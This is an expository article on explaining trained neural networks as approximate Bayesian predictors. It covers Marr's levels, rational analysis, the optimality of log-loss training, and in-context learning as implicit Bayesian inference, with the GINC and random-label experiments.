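# Explaining neural networks as optimal Bayesian predictors

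## Levels of analysis, rational analysis and the Bayesian predictor

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights, example by example, until the network's outputs score well on a measure its designers chose. Even when the trained network works, people often can't tell how from its weights. One way to explain such a network is to ask, before examining its weights, what problem it was trained on and what the best possible solution would be. If the network comes close to that solution, we can use the solution to predict what the network will do. Researchers call this kind of explanation normative. The leading example treats a network trained to predict sequences as an approximation to a Bayesian predictor, which averages over all hypotheses about the source of a sequence, giving more weight to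 those that fit the evidence so far. This style of explanation predates today's networks and comes from the study of human vision and memory.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued that a machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register (Marr, 1982). The computational level covers what the register does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing. The total doesn't depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr was nearly right that these rules define addition, but the cube root of the sum of the cubes also obeys all four, so the list needs a further rule. This matters a little because a computational-level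 explanation depends heavily on the claim that the problem determines the solution.

The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes to add them. With Arabic numerals, it can add the rightmost digits first and carry. Binary needs a different carrying rule, and Roman numerals make addition awkward. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps, such as wheels, transistors, or the neurons of a child who adds by the same method. Marr also gave the example of a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that played tic-tac-toe by a standard algorithm that cannot lose. The three levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing that the register adds still leaves many possible explanations of how it does so.

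The same division applies to a language model, a network that produces text. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses grammar as an example. The claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically is at the computational level. The claim that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the verb to match is at the algorithmic level. The claim that particular neurons encode singular and plural is at the implementation level.

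Some writers apply Marr's levels to the training process rather than to the trained network, so that "the algorithm" means the learning algorithm and "the implementation" means the software. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) distinguishes this usage from claims about the trained network. Accounts of networks as optimal predictors are claims about the trained network, and there the algorithmic level is the hard one to describe. Without some interpretation of what the internal numbers represent, the only available description of the algorithm is the full sequence of arithmetic from input to output, which is accurate but uninformative.

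The computational level, by contrast, is easier to specify for networks than for brains. A psychologist has to guess what human memory is for, but as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out, people wrote the network's training objective.

### Rational analysis and the ideal observer

Marr's scheme says where an explanation in terms of the problem belongs, and the psychologist John Anderson supplied a procedure for building one. Anderson, in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), asked whether one could predict human thinking by assuming that it is an optimal response to the demands of its environment. He called the method rational analysis. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, set out its six steps and work them through for forgetting:

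1. Specify the goal. A memory should be available to the degree that its owner is likely to need it.
2. Model the environment. A reader who met a fact about Iraq one sentence ago may well need it in the next sentence. If the last mention was several days ago, probably not.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits of the machinery. Anderson assumed only that people search their memories one item at a time, at a fixed cost C per item.
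4. Derive the optimal behaviour. If p is the probability that an item is needed and G the gain from retrieving it, the search should stop once pG falls below C.
5. Compare the result with what people do. On Anderson's model of the environment the chance of needing an item falls as a power of the time since its last use, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so recall should fall in the same way.
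6. Revise the assumptions and go round again.

Almost all the work happens in the second step, and critics have complained that a theorist can invent whatever environment fits the data. Anderson and Schooler answered part of this by counting how often words recur in *New York Times* headlines, where the pattern resembled the one the memory model assumed. For a small network the complaint loses most of its force, since the experimenter wrote the program that generated the training data. For a large language model it comes back: the environment is an enormous body of text, often one that outsiders cannot inspect. (Whether a proof that some behaviour is optimal explains the behaviour at all is a separate dispute.)

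Even a rough version of the method can give predictions that the task alone would not suggest. Ku and colleagues describe one by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where commonness is irrelevant. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. The number 30 is presumably more common in ordinary text.

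Rational analysis is closely related to the ideal observer, which researchers on perception use to model the best performance anyone could achieve with the information available. They compare this with the performance of real people. Early studies applied it to the detection of very faint light, where the small number of light quanta limits what any eye could do. In *The Bayesian boom*, Hahn (2014) describes how modellers then add known human limits to the ideal observer, one after another, until its performance matches that of people. Some papers on neural networks use "ideal observer" for the Bayesian predictor itself.

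"Normative" here means optimal for a stated objective, not morally good. A network that perfectly predicted the wording of fraudulent emails would meet the norm for its task. The norm changes with the objective, even when the evidence is the same. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Bayesian Statistics* (Miller, 2015), health officials must decide what share of a town to provide for when one person in a survey of 30 has a disease. If providing too little is ten times as bad as providing too much, the best choice is about 8% of the town, although the rate in the survey was about 3%. If both errors were equally bad, the best choice would be smaller.

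### The Bayesian predictor on a coin

The Bayesian treatment of a coin with an unknown chance of heads, θ, begins with a prior, a probability distribution that represents how plausible each value of θ is before any flips. Bayes used the uniform prior, under which every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If the coin then comes up heads seven times in ten flips, the likelihood, which is the probability of those flips for each value of θ, is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, which represents how plausible each value of θ is after the flips. With the uniform prior, the posterior peaks at 0.7 and has substantial weight on either side.

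What a predictor has to supply is a probability for the next flip, and for that it averages θ over the whole posterior:

∫ θ · θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ ÷ ∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = (1/1980) ÷ (1/1320) = 8/12

The result, 8/12 or about 0.67, is the posterior predictive probability of heads. With a uniform prior, this probability is always (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which is the fraction of heads after adding one extra head and one extra tail to the data.

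The obvious alternative is to predict with the single best-fitting value of θ, 7/10. The two methods differ only slightly after ten flips, but much more after one. Tewari (2025), in *Discrete Binary Distributions*, notes that after a single head the best-fitting coin never lands tails, whereas averaging under the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 2/3.

The prediction depends on the prior as well as the flips. Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of cognition*, imagine a box with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. Ten heads in a row favour the biased coin by about 357 to 1. Seven heads in ten favour the fair coin by about 2 to 1, and the probability of another head is then 0.63, a little below the 0.67 that the uniform prior gave. With the two-coin prior, the prediction can never exceed 0.9, however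 many heads come up. Both Bayesian predictors are optimal for coins drawn from their own priors.

Neither predictor needs to store the order of the flips, only running totals of heads and tails. There are 120 ways to arrange seven heads and three tails, and all of them lead to the same prediction, because the likelihood depends only on the counts. The flips are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not change their joint probability. The counts (7, 3) are a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to predicting the future.

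### Networks that predict sequences

Language models do the same kind of job on text, which they process as tokens (words or pieces of words). In next-token prediction, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far.

The usual score for such predictions is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. A predictor that gave heads a probability of 8/12 has a loss of 0.58 bits if heads comes up and 1.58 bits if tails does. Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, and a predictor that had ruled out tails would have an infinite loss on the first tail.

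The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p. It is the sum over outcomes x of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), which equals the average extra log loss from predicting with q instead of p when the outcomes follow p. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If a network gives heads a probability of 0.70 and the Bayesian predictor gives 0.67, the divergence is about 0.004 bits. This is the network's gap to Bayes on that flip, meaning its extra expected log loss compared with the Bayesian predictor.

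This property removes a difficulty that Chater and Oaksford raise for rational analysis in general, which is that a nearly optimal score need not mean nearly optimal behaviour. For example, a salesman looking for the shortest route through many towns has many nearly shortest routes to choose from, and some of them look nothing like the shortest one. Under log loss, however, a predictor with a nearly optimal score must make nearly optimal forecasts, at least on average and for the kind of sequence used to compute the score.

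Most of the networks studied in this literature are recurrent networks or transformers. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a memory state of fixed size, which is its only source of information about earlier items. A transformer, the design behind current large language models, keeps the earlier items in its input available and computes each prediction by combining information from them, with weights that depend on their content.

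Experimenters often draw the training sequences from a hidden Markov model, a source whose hidden state changes at random from one step to the next. At each step, the source emits a visible symbol with probabilities that depend on the state. For example, a dealer might flip a coin repeatedly and now and then swap a fair coin for a biased one, out of sight. Recent flips then reveal more than old ones about which coin is in use, so counts of heads and tails are no longer enough. The predictor must use the belief state, which is the posterior distribution over the hidden states given the observations so far.

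In-context learning is a network's adaptation to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model may read a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and then translate the next word on the list. Meta-training deliberately produces this ability by training a single network on many sequences, each from a different latent task (a hidden source or rule drawn anew for that sequence). No label identifies the task, so the network can lower its loss only by using the earlier part of a sequence to predict the later part.

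In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a small recurrent network of 20 units to predict coin flips. For each of 100,000 sequences, they drew a coin's bias at random, generated ten flips, had the network predict each flip from the ones before, and adjusted its weights to reduce the log loss. The Bayesian predictor is the best possible one for this training, and the proof is short.

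### Three questions about the optimum

We have to measure whether trained networks approximate the optimum at all. For the coin network, we can calculate the optimal prediction, 8/12, and compare it with the network's output. Nobody can write down the prior implied by a large language model's training text, so the comparison there has to be indirect.

A network whose predictions match the Bayesian predictor's may not compute them in the same way. When Ortega and colleagues plotted their network's memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the grid of possible head and tail counts, with "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" leading to nearly the same point. This suggests that the network keeps the sufficient statistic, which here is the counts. But the training objective depends only on the predictions, so it does not force the network to keep the counts and discard the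 rest. They also note that training runs from different random starting weights can produce different internal mechanisms.

A network that matches the Bayesian predictor in training conditions may not match it in new ones. The coin network was trained only on sequences of at most ten flips. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the Bayesian predictor gives a probability of 701/1002 that the next flip is heads, but a network could agree with it exactly on every sequence of ten flips and still give a different number here.

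## Why training on prediction favours the Bayesian predictor

Training to reduce the log loss pushes the coin network towards the formula (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), even though nobody gave it the formula. This happens because, on sequences generated in this way, no predictor has a lower expected log loss than the Bayesian one.

### From a latent task to a prediction

Ortega and colleagues draw the latent task τ behind each training sequence from a prior w(τ). The log loss on the sequence depends on its symbols and the network's predictions, but not on τ.

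Since τ is hidden, what matters to the loss is how often each sequence x turns up overall:

ξ(x) = Σ w(τ) P(x | τ), summed over all tasks τ

This distribution, ξ, is called the mixture. The box from the previous section holds one fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time. If each training sequence is two flips of a coin drawn from the box, the probability of two heads is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.81 = 0.53. The probability is 0.17 for heads then tails, 0.17 for tails then heads, and 0.13 for two tails. Out of 1,000 training sequences, about 700 will begin with heads, and about 530 of those will continue with heads. After a first head, a network that learned only this frequency would give a second head a probability of 530/700, or about 0.757.

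Bayes' rule gives the same number by a longer route. After one head, the biased coin has a posterior probability of 0.45/0.70, about 0.643, and averaging over the two coins gives 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 ≈ 0.757. The two calculations agree for any set of tasks. If x₍<t₎ stands for the symbols before step t, then

ξ(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = Σ P(τ | x₍<t₎) P(xₜ | x₍<t₎, τ)

The left side is the frequency with which xₜ follows that past in the training distribution, and the right side is the posterior predictive. Ortega and colleagues therefore call the training samples "Bayes-filtered". Because the sampling has already averaged over tasks, the network can approach the Bayesian predictor by fitting the statistics of its data, without a built-in module for Bayesian inference.

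Researchers call this amortised inference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the network learns the computationally demanding inference rule once, during training, and then reuses it without running Bayes' rule over a written-down prior. Some engineers do this on purpose with prior-data fitted networks. They train the network on artificial data tables drawn from a prior they chose, and it then predicts the missing labels in new tables. *Position* (2025) notes that the network outputs the posterior predictive directly, without first computing a posterior over the latent variables.

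### The proof

Let q be any predictor, and let q(x) be the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive symbols of x, so that its total log loss on x is −log q(x). Adding and subtracting log ξ(x) splits the expected loss in two:

E[−log q(x)] = −Σ ξ(x) log ξ(x) + Σ ξ(x) log(ξ(x)/q(x)) = H(ξ) + KL(ξ‖q)

H(ξ) is the entropy of the training distribution. It depends only on how the sequences are generated, so changing the network cannot affect it. The KL divergence is the network's gap to the Bayesian predictor, summed over the whole sequence.

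It remains to show that the divergence is never negative. For any positive z, ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q(x)/ξ(x) and summing over the sequences that have positive probability gives

−KL(ξ‖q) = Σ ξ(x) ln(q(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ ξ(x) ≤ 0

The logarithms here are natural. Equality requires q(x) = ξ(x) for every one of these sequences, so the step-by-step predictions must also agree. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument for whole sequences. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) applies it one context at a time. If the divergence is never negative in any context, its average cannot be negative.

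The entropy of two flips from the box is 1.737 bits. A predictor that ignores the first flip and always gives heads a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 1.763 bits, so its gap is about 0.025 bits.

When two networks face the same distribution, the entropy cancels, so the difference between their expected losses equals the difference between their gaps. In this sense, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) are right in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that better models get closer to the Bayesian ideal. But nobody knows the entropy of the text that language models train on, so we can't tell from a language model's loss how close the model is to that ideal.

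### What the proof takes for granted

The proof requires log loss, or at least another proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose best expected value comes from reporting the true probabilities. Under squared error on a numerical target, the best output is the posterior mean, and nothing trains the network to represent the spread around it. If only the share of correct guesses counts, any probability of heads above one half is as good as 0.757. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that the Bayesian prediction also fails to minimise the expected squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. If the trainer scored the first prediction by this distance from the true coin's probabilities, the best prediction would be about 0.72 for heads rather than 0.70. A network trained for reward learns a policy instead of a forecast, although Ortega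 and colleagues point out that its training data are still Bayes-filtered.

The mixture of tasks also has to stay fixed. If the trainer switches to a box with nine biased coins for every fair one, the best prediction after one head rises from 0.757 to 0.877. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*: the unique optimum for each distribution over tasks is that distribution's posterior predictive.

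The proof depends on the latent tasks only through the overall distribution ξ. Any fixed source of sequences has an optimal next-symbol prediction, and the tasks let us interpret that prediction as an average over hypotheses. The designer doesn't have to draw the tasks deliberately. Ortega and colleagues consider a network with finitely many memory states that reads one endless stream. The network must return to some state repeatedly, and the stretches between visits act like separate sequences from different tasks. The designer then has little control over which tasks these are.

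Expected loss averages over everything the source could produce, but training uses a finite sample. The predictor that minimises the loss on that sample is the empirical distribution of the training sequences, provided the network can represent it (*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) explains this). This makes little difference for the coin network, because even the rarest sequences of ten flips, those with five heads and five tails, should each appear about 36 times in 100,000 sequences. With 100 flips, nearly every sequence containing more than a few heads and a few tails would be unique. The exact minimiser would then predict the rest of a training sequence with certainty once the opening flips had identified it. It would also give zero probability to sequences missing from the sample, which makes its gap to Bayes infinite. The theorem doesn't explain why networks often do better than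 this.

An architecture that cannot represent the Bayesian predictor will at best reach the closest predictor it can represent, with closeness measured by KL(ξ‖q). *Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference For Prediction* (2018) derives this for a restricted family of predictions. For example, a model without memory makes the same prediction at a given step whatever came before. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues proved that such a model, however flexible otherwise, cannot in general match the Bayesian mixture, because the posterior depends on the past. On the box of two coins, its best prediction is a constant 0.7. The theorem is the same for every architecture, so only experiments can establish which ones reach the Bayesian predictor. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), transformers came very close in tests, while feed-forward networks of matched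 capacity failed.

Even when the right weights exist, there is no general guarantee that training will find them in a large network. Hülskamp and colleagues split the gap to Bayes into an approximation error due to the architecture, an estimation error due to finite data, and an optimisation error due to training stopping at worse weights. They trained several prior-data fitted networks of identical design on separate artificial data. The estimation error fell roughly in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of training tables, as expected from theory. But the networks still disagreed. For one design, pairs of networks chose different labels for 9.1% of test points at around 10,000 training tables and for 7.6% at the largest scale. The same pattern appeared on artificial test data. When two networks disagree about a label, at most one of them can match the Bayesian predictor on that point.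 Hülskamp and colleagues suspect that the disagreements fall on inputs that are rare in training, where errors add little to the training loss.

### Nearly optimal on average

In practice, the gap is small but not zero. Li and Teng prove that if the gap is η bits per sequence, replacing the Bayesian predictor with the network adds at most about 0.69η to the squared prediction error, averaged over tasks in their training proportions. The extra error on a single task can be larger, of order η/w for a task that supplies a share w of the training sequences. For example, with a gap of 0.01 bits, the network's log loss could be about 10 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's on a task that supplies one training sequence in 1,000.

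To prove that this can happen, they start with the ideal predictor and pick an opening that one rare task always produces and other tasks almost never do. They then replace the N predictions after that opening with even odds. If the opening has probability p overall, this adds at most pN bits to the expected loss. But on the rare task, the predictor makes all N bad predictions every time. A near-optimal overall score is therefore weak evidence that a network makes Bayesian predictions on tasks that were rare in training.

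### The uncertainty that remains

The Bayesian predictor makes errors too. Someone who knew which coin was in use would still have an expected loss of 0.734 bits on the second flip, because the flip is random. The expected loss is 0.856 bits for the Bayesian predictor, which has only the first flip to go on, and 0.881 bits for the predictor that always gives 0.7. So uncertainty about the coin adds about 0.12 bits, and ignoring the first flip adds another 0.025. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* (2021) identifies the extra loss from not knowing the task as a mutual information, which is the amount of information that learning the task would give about the next outcome, given the data so far.

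Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a theory first posted in 2025, make the corresponding split for squared error. In their setting, a hidden function f generates noisy examples (input, output), and the network M must predict the value of f at a new input. The best prediction is the posterior mean of f at that input, M_Bayes. The network's risk, averaged over contexts of different lengths, is

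R(M) = E[(M − M_Bayes)²] + E[posterior variance of f]

The two parts are called the Bayes Gap and the Posterior Variance. The identity follows from writing M − f as (M − M_Bayes) + (M_Bayes − f) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because M_Bayes is the mean of f given the context. More or better training can shrink only the Bayes Gap, since the Posterior Variance shrinks only with more examples in the context.

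Their main result bounds the Bayes Gap after training on N sequences of p examples each:

E[Bayes Gap] ≲ m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

The sign ≲ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features that the network computes from each example, d is the number of input variables plus one, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the examples. Extra features let the network approximate the Bayesian predictor more closely, which shrinks the first term, but they also give it more to learn from the same data, which raises the second. With the best choice of m, the bound becomes (pN)^(−2α/(d+2α)) + 1/N. For a smooth problem (α = 1), halving the first of these terms takes four times as many training examples with one input variable and about 2,900 times as many with 20.

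"Provably" in the title needs qualifying. The identity holds for any bounded predictor, including an untrained network, so it cannot by itself show that a network is Bayesian. The bound can, but Wakayama and Suzuki prove it only for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight. It also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss. In their experiments with a standard transformer, the gap shrank as N and p grew, and a formula of the same form as the bound explained about 91% of its variation. Formulas with N alone or p alone explained 3% or less.

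A second theorem covers tasks of several types, such as linear and non-linear functions. If each new example is, on average, evidence against every wrong type, the extra prediction error from not knowing the type falls exponentially with the number of examples in the context. The remaining error comes from the difficulty of learning a function of the right type.

### Bayes over tasks and Bayes over weights

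The phrase "Bayesian neural network" usually refers to a network whose designer puts a prior on the weights, updates it on the training data, and averages the predictions of many possible settings of the weights. The theorem in this section concerns a single network whose weights are fixed after training. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not claim a posterior over weights, only that the network's outputs match the posterior predictive over latent tasks.

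The posterior over the coin network's weights depends on its 100,000 training sequences, while the posterior over the current coin depends on the flips in the current sequence. Hülskamp and colleagues note that as the training data grow without limit, the posterior over weights concentrates on the settings that minimise the loss. After one head from the box of two coins, a network with those weights should still treat the coin's identity as uncertain, with probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357 for the two coins.

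The latent task can itself be a set of weights. In one experiment, a small network with randomly drawn weights labelled each table, and a larger network learned to predict the labels. The ideal prediction averages over all the weights the small network might have had. The larger network came close to this average with its own weights fixed.

Hülskamp and colleagues also averaged over the larger kind of network by training up to eight copies independently and pooling their predictions. A pool's log loss can never be worse than the average of its members' losses, and theirs was better by 1.7% to 3.1% on real tables of up to 1,000 rows. Pooling reduces errors that differ from copy to copy, but not errors that all the copies share. So averaging over weights can compensate for imperfect training, but it is not what makes a network's predictions Bayesian about the task.

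### Sequences that training never produces

Each context's contribution to the expected loss is weighted by its probability, so a context with probability zero contributes nothing, whatever the network predicts there. Suppose each training sequence comes from repeatedly flipping one of two trick coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. No training sequence contains both outcomes. After a head and then a tail, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and two networks that both achieve the lowest possible expected loss can give entirely different predictions. The theorem therefore determines the optimal predictions only on the support of the training distribution, which is the set of sequences with positive probability.

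The support includes every sequence that the training tasks could produce, even if a new task produced it. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time is not in the box with the fair coin and the 90% coin, but those two coins could produce any sequence of flips that the new coin produces. The theorem therefore still fixes the prediction after each sequence as a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.9, although this is no longer the best prediction for the coin in use. Sequences longer than any in training fall outside the support, so the theorem does not fix the predictions for them.

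## In-context learning as inference about a hidden concept

The coin network was trained and tested on the same kind of sequence, but a language model's prompts often differ from its training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on ordinary documents, few of which list unrelated examples of one task. Yet after lines stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, its most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, just as it must infer the kind of document to continue ordinary text.

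### Documents and prompts

In their model of text, each document has one concept, τ, drawn from a prior w(τ). This concept, which is the latent task of the previous section, sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model that generates the tokens. For example, the concept behind a short biography might usually lead from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. The concept stays the same throughout the document, while the hidden state changes from token to token.

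A prompt consists of n examples that share a concept τ*, with a delimiter such as a line break after each, and then a test input. Each example has k tokens, the last of which is the answer. Xie and colleagues generate each example by running the hidden Markov model for τ* from a fresh starting state. The text within an example therefore resembles training text, but the transitions between examples do not. In a biography, "German" is seldom followed directly by "Mahatma Gandhi", so the whole prompt is a very improbable document.

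This explanation assumes that the network has learned the training distribution exactly. Its answer is then the posterior predictive, which averages the predictions under each concept τ, weighted by P(τ | prompt). If that weight moves onto τ*, the concept behind the prompt, as examples accumulate, the network's answer approaches the prediction based on τ* alone.

### How the examples outweigh the joins

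The posterior odds of a wrong concept τ against τ* are

P(τ | prompt) / P(τ* | prompt) = [w(τ)/w(τ*)] × exp(n · rₙ(τ))

where rₙ(τ) is the log of P(prompt | τ)/P(prompt | τ*), divided by n. If rₙ(τ) settles at a negative value, the odds of the wrong concept shrink exponentially with the number of examples.

The difficulty is that the examples are not independent under the training distribution, because the hidden state carries over from one to the next. Delimiters limit the damage. Only certain hidden states can produce one, and Xie and colleagues assume that no concept produces them much more readily than another. This lets them split the likelihood into one factor per example, with a bounded error for each. With many examples, rₙ(τ) then ends up below

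−Σ KLⱼ(τ*‖τ) + ε_start + ε_delim, summed over the k tokens of an example

KLⱼ is the average divergence between the true distribution of the j-th token and τ's prediction for it. The two ε terms cap the misleading evidence from the unusual starting states and from the delimiters. The concept τ* is distinguishable if, for every wrong concept, the sum of the divergences exceeds the sum of the two ε terms.

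Adding examples is guaranteed to strengthen the evidence for τ* only if each example is long enough to outweigh the error its join can introduce. Suppose each token provides, on average, half a bit of evidence against a wrong concept, and each join can introduce an error of at most 3 bits. Ten-token examples then give a net gain of at least 2 bits each, so ten examples shift the odds towards τ* by a factor of about a million. Four-token examples provide only 2 bits each, less than the possible error, so adding more of them doesn't guarantee a shift towards τ*.

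If τ* is distinguishable, the predictor's top answer converges to the most likely answer under τ*. The theorem covers only the top answer, not its probability. It also requires the starting states in the prompt to resemble those that follow a delimiter in training. For concepts that are not distinguishable, Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the extra error shrinks roughly as 1/k. Concepts that are hard to tell apart tend to give similar answers, so confusing them adds little error.

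### The GINC experiment

GINC is a synthetic dataset built to test the theory, with five equally likely concepts and 1,000 documents of about 10,000 tokens each. Every hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table lists the token for each pair. In natural language, the entity might be Einstein and the property his nationality. The entity usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the property changes quickly, in a pattern that depends on the concept.

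They trained transformers of 4, 12 and 16 layers and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The test prompts had up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, for both architectures. With 64 examples of ten tokens, the results were:

| Network | Loss on new documents (50 symbols) | Accuracy (50 symbols) | Accuracy (150 symbols) |
|---|---|---|---|
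| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% | 93% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% | 98% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% | 98% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 96% | 99% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each symbol reveals more about the hidden state. With 50 symbols, the LSTM was far more accurate than the larger transformers despite its slightly higher loss. This is a problem for the assumption that the network fits the training distribution exactly. Prompts are so improbable under that distribution that a network can handle them badly while barely raising its loss, as with the rare tasks in the previous section.

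Part of the effect of size arose because Xie and colleagues gave every size of transformer the same number of training steps, which left the smaller ones undertrained. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, repeated the experiment with about the same total computation for every size, and the 4-layer and 16-layer models reached the same loss. They also fitted a formula derived from Bayes' rule to the curve of the models' performance as the number of examples grew. The fitted prior over the five concepts was roughly uniform, which matches the data. Of the formulas they compared, the Bayesian one best predicted the rest of the curve from its first 5%, but formulas not based on Bayes' rule fit whole curves about as well.

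In-context learning disappeared when Xie and colleagues trained on a single concept or on random transitions. This fits the account, because there was no useful concept to infer. In-context learning also failed on five concepts that were absent from training. A Bayesian predictor with a prior over only the five training concepts would fail on them too, so the theory does not cover in-context learning of new concepts.

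The effect of order is harder to interpret. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In GINC, the entity tends to persist across a delimiter, so even the exact Bayesian predictor's answers could depend somewhat on which example came last. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) counts order effects as departures from the ideal because it treats the examples as exchangeable. Xie and colleagues scored the networks against the correct answers, not against the exact Bayesian predictor, so we can't tell how much of the variation was a departure from it.

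In another version, with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the joins between examples were distracting. This result is consistent with their theorem, which concerns the limit of many examples, but the theorem doesn't predict it.

### From GINC to natural text

Critics have long complained that Bayesian explanations can assume whatever environment fits the behavior. The same complaint applies here, because nobody has a list of the concepts behind natural text. One can explain a model's success at a task by supposing that its training text contained a suitable concept, and its failure by supposing that the concept was missing.

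Xie and colleagues made one small check on GPT-3, using a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 70.7% with five long examples, 69.8% with five short ones, and 69.6% when the short ones were repeated to match the length of the long ones. Longer examples did better, as the theory predicts, but the differences are tiny and other theories could also explain them. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues, lists several alternatives, including that transformers run something like gradient descent on the examples, or that particular circuits copy earlier patterns. These are mostly claims about the algorithm, so they could be true alongside the Bayesian account. The early dispute was about labels, and later researchers found ways to test whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another, which doesn't require knowing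 the prior.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six language models 16 labelled examples of a task and then replaced the labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets and two prompting methods, average performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Other changes often lowered performance more. For example, replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the models they tested. They concluded that examples mainly help a model locate a task it has already learned, and that in a strict sense the model doesn't learn a new one.

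This seems to count against the Bayesian account, since a predictor that weighs evidence should do worse when the evidence is wrong. The reply is that every token of an example, not just the label, contributes to the sum in the distinguishability condition. Sixteen film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", indicate that the task is about sentiment even if the labels are scrambled.

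That reply is incomplete, because the inputs and format are also consistent with a concept in which reviews carry arbitrary labels. Suppose the sentiment concept gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the arbitrary one gives each label 0.5. If eight of the 16 labels are wrong, the evidence favours the arbitrary concept by about 3,500 to 1. The correct label is still the top answer, because any weighted average of 0.9 and 0.5 is above 0.5. The prediction becomes less confident, but Min and colleagues scored only the top answers.

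Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also examined the probabilities that LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models gave to answers. Wherever a model did better than guessing when its examples had correct labels, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the correct answer. The drop grew with the number of examples. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that random labels clearly hurt performance on most datasets when the examples resembled the question.

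Consistently wrong labels are harder for the Bayesian account to explain. Under the same assumptions, 16 reversed labels favour a "reversed sentiment" concept by 9¹⁶ to 1, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Yet when Min and colleagues gave two models classification examples with every label wrong, one model kept 92% of the benefit of examples. (Some of these tasks had more than two labels, so the wrong labels didn't always follow one rule.) The models that Kossen and colleagues tested partly learned reversed labels, but their confidence stopped rising before it reached its usual level. A Bayesian predictor that treated the examples as independent, and gave reversed labels any appreciable prior, would have become nearly certain.

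They also switched the labelling rule partway through the prompt and found that later examples counted for more. Giving later examples more weight is wrong under a prior in which the rule is fixed, but it could be right under one in which the rule may change, as with the dealer who swaps coins.

Newer models have replaced all of these, but studies from 2025 still disagree about whether models can learn reversed labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested could do so on tasks that depend on understanding the context. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), in-context learning alone performed very poorly when "yes" and "no" swapped meanings in a navigation puzzle. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot flip their labels.

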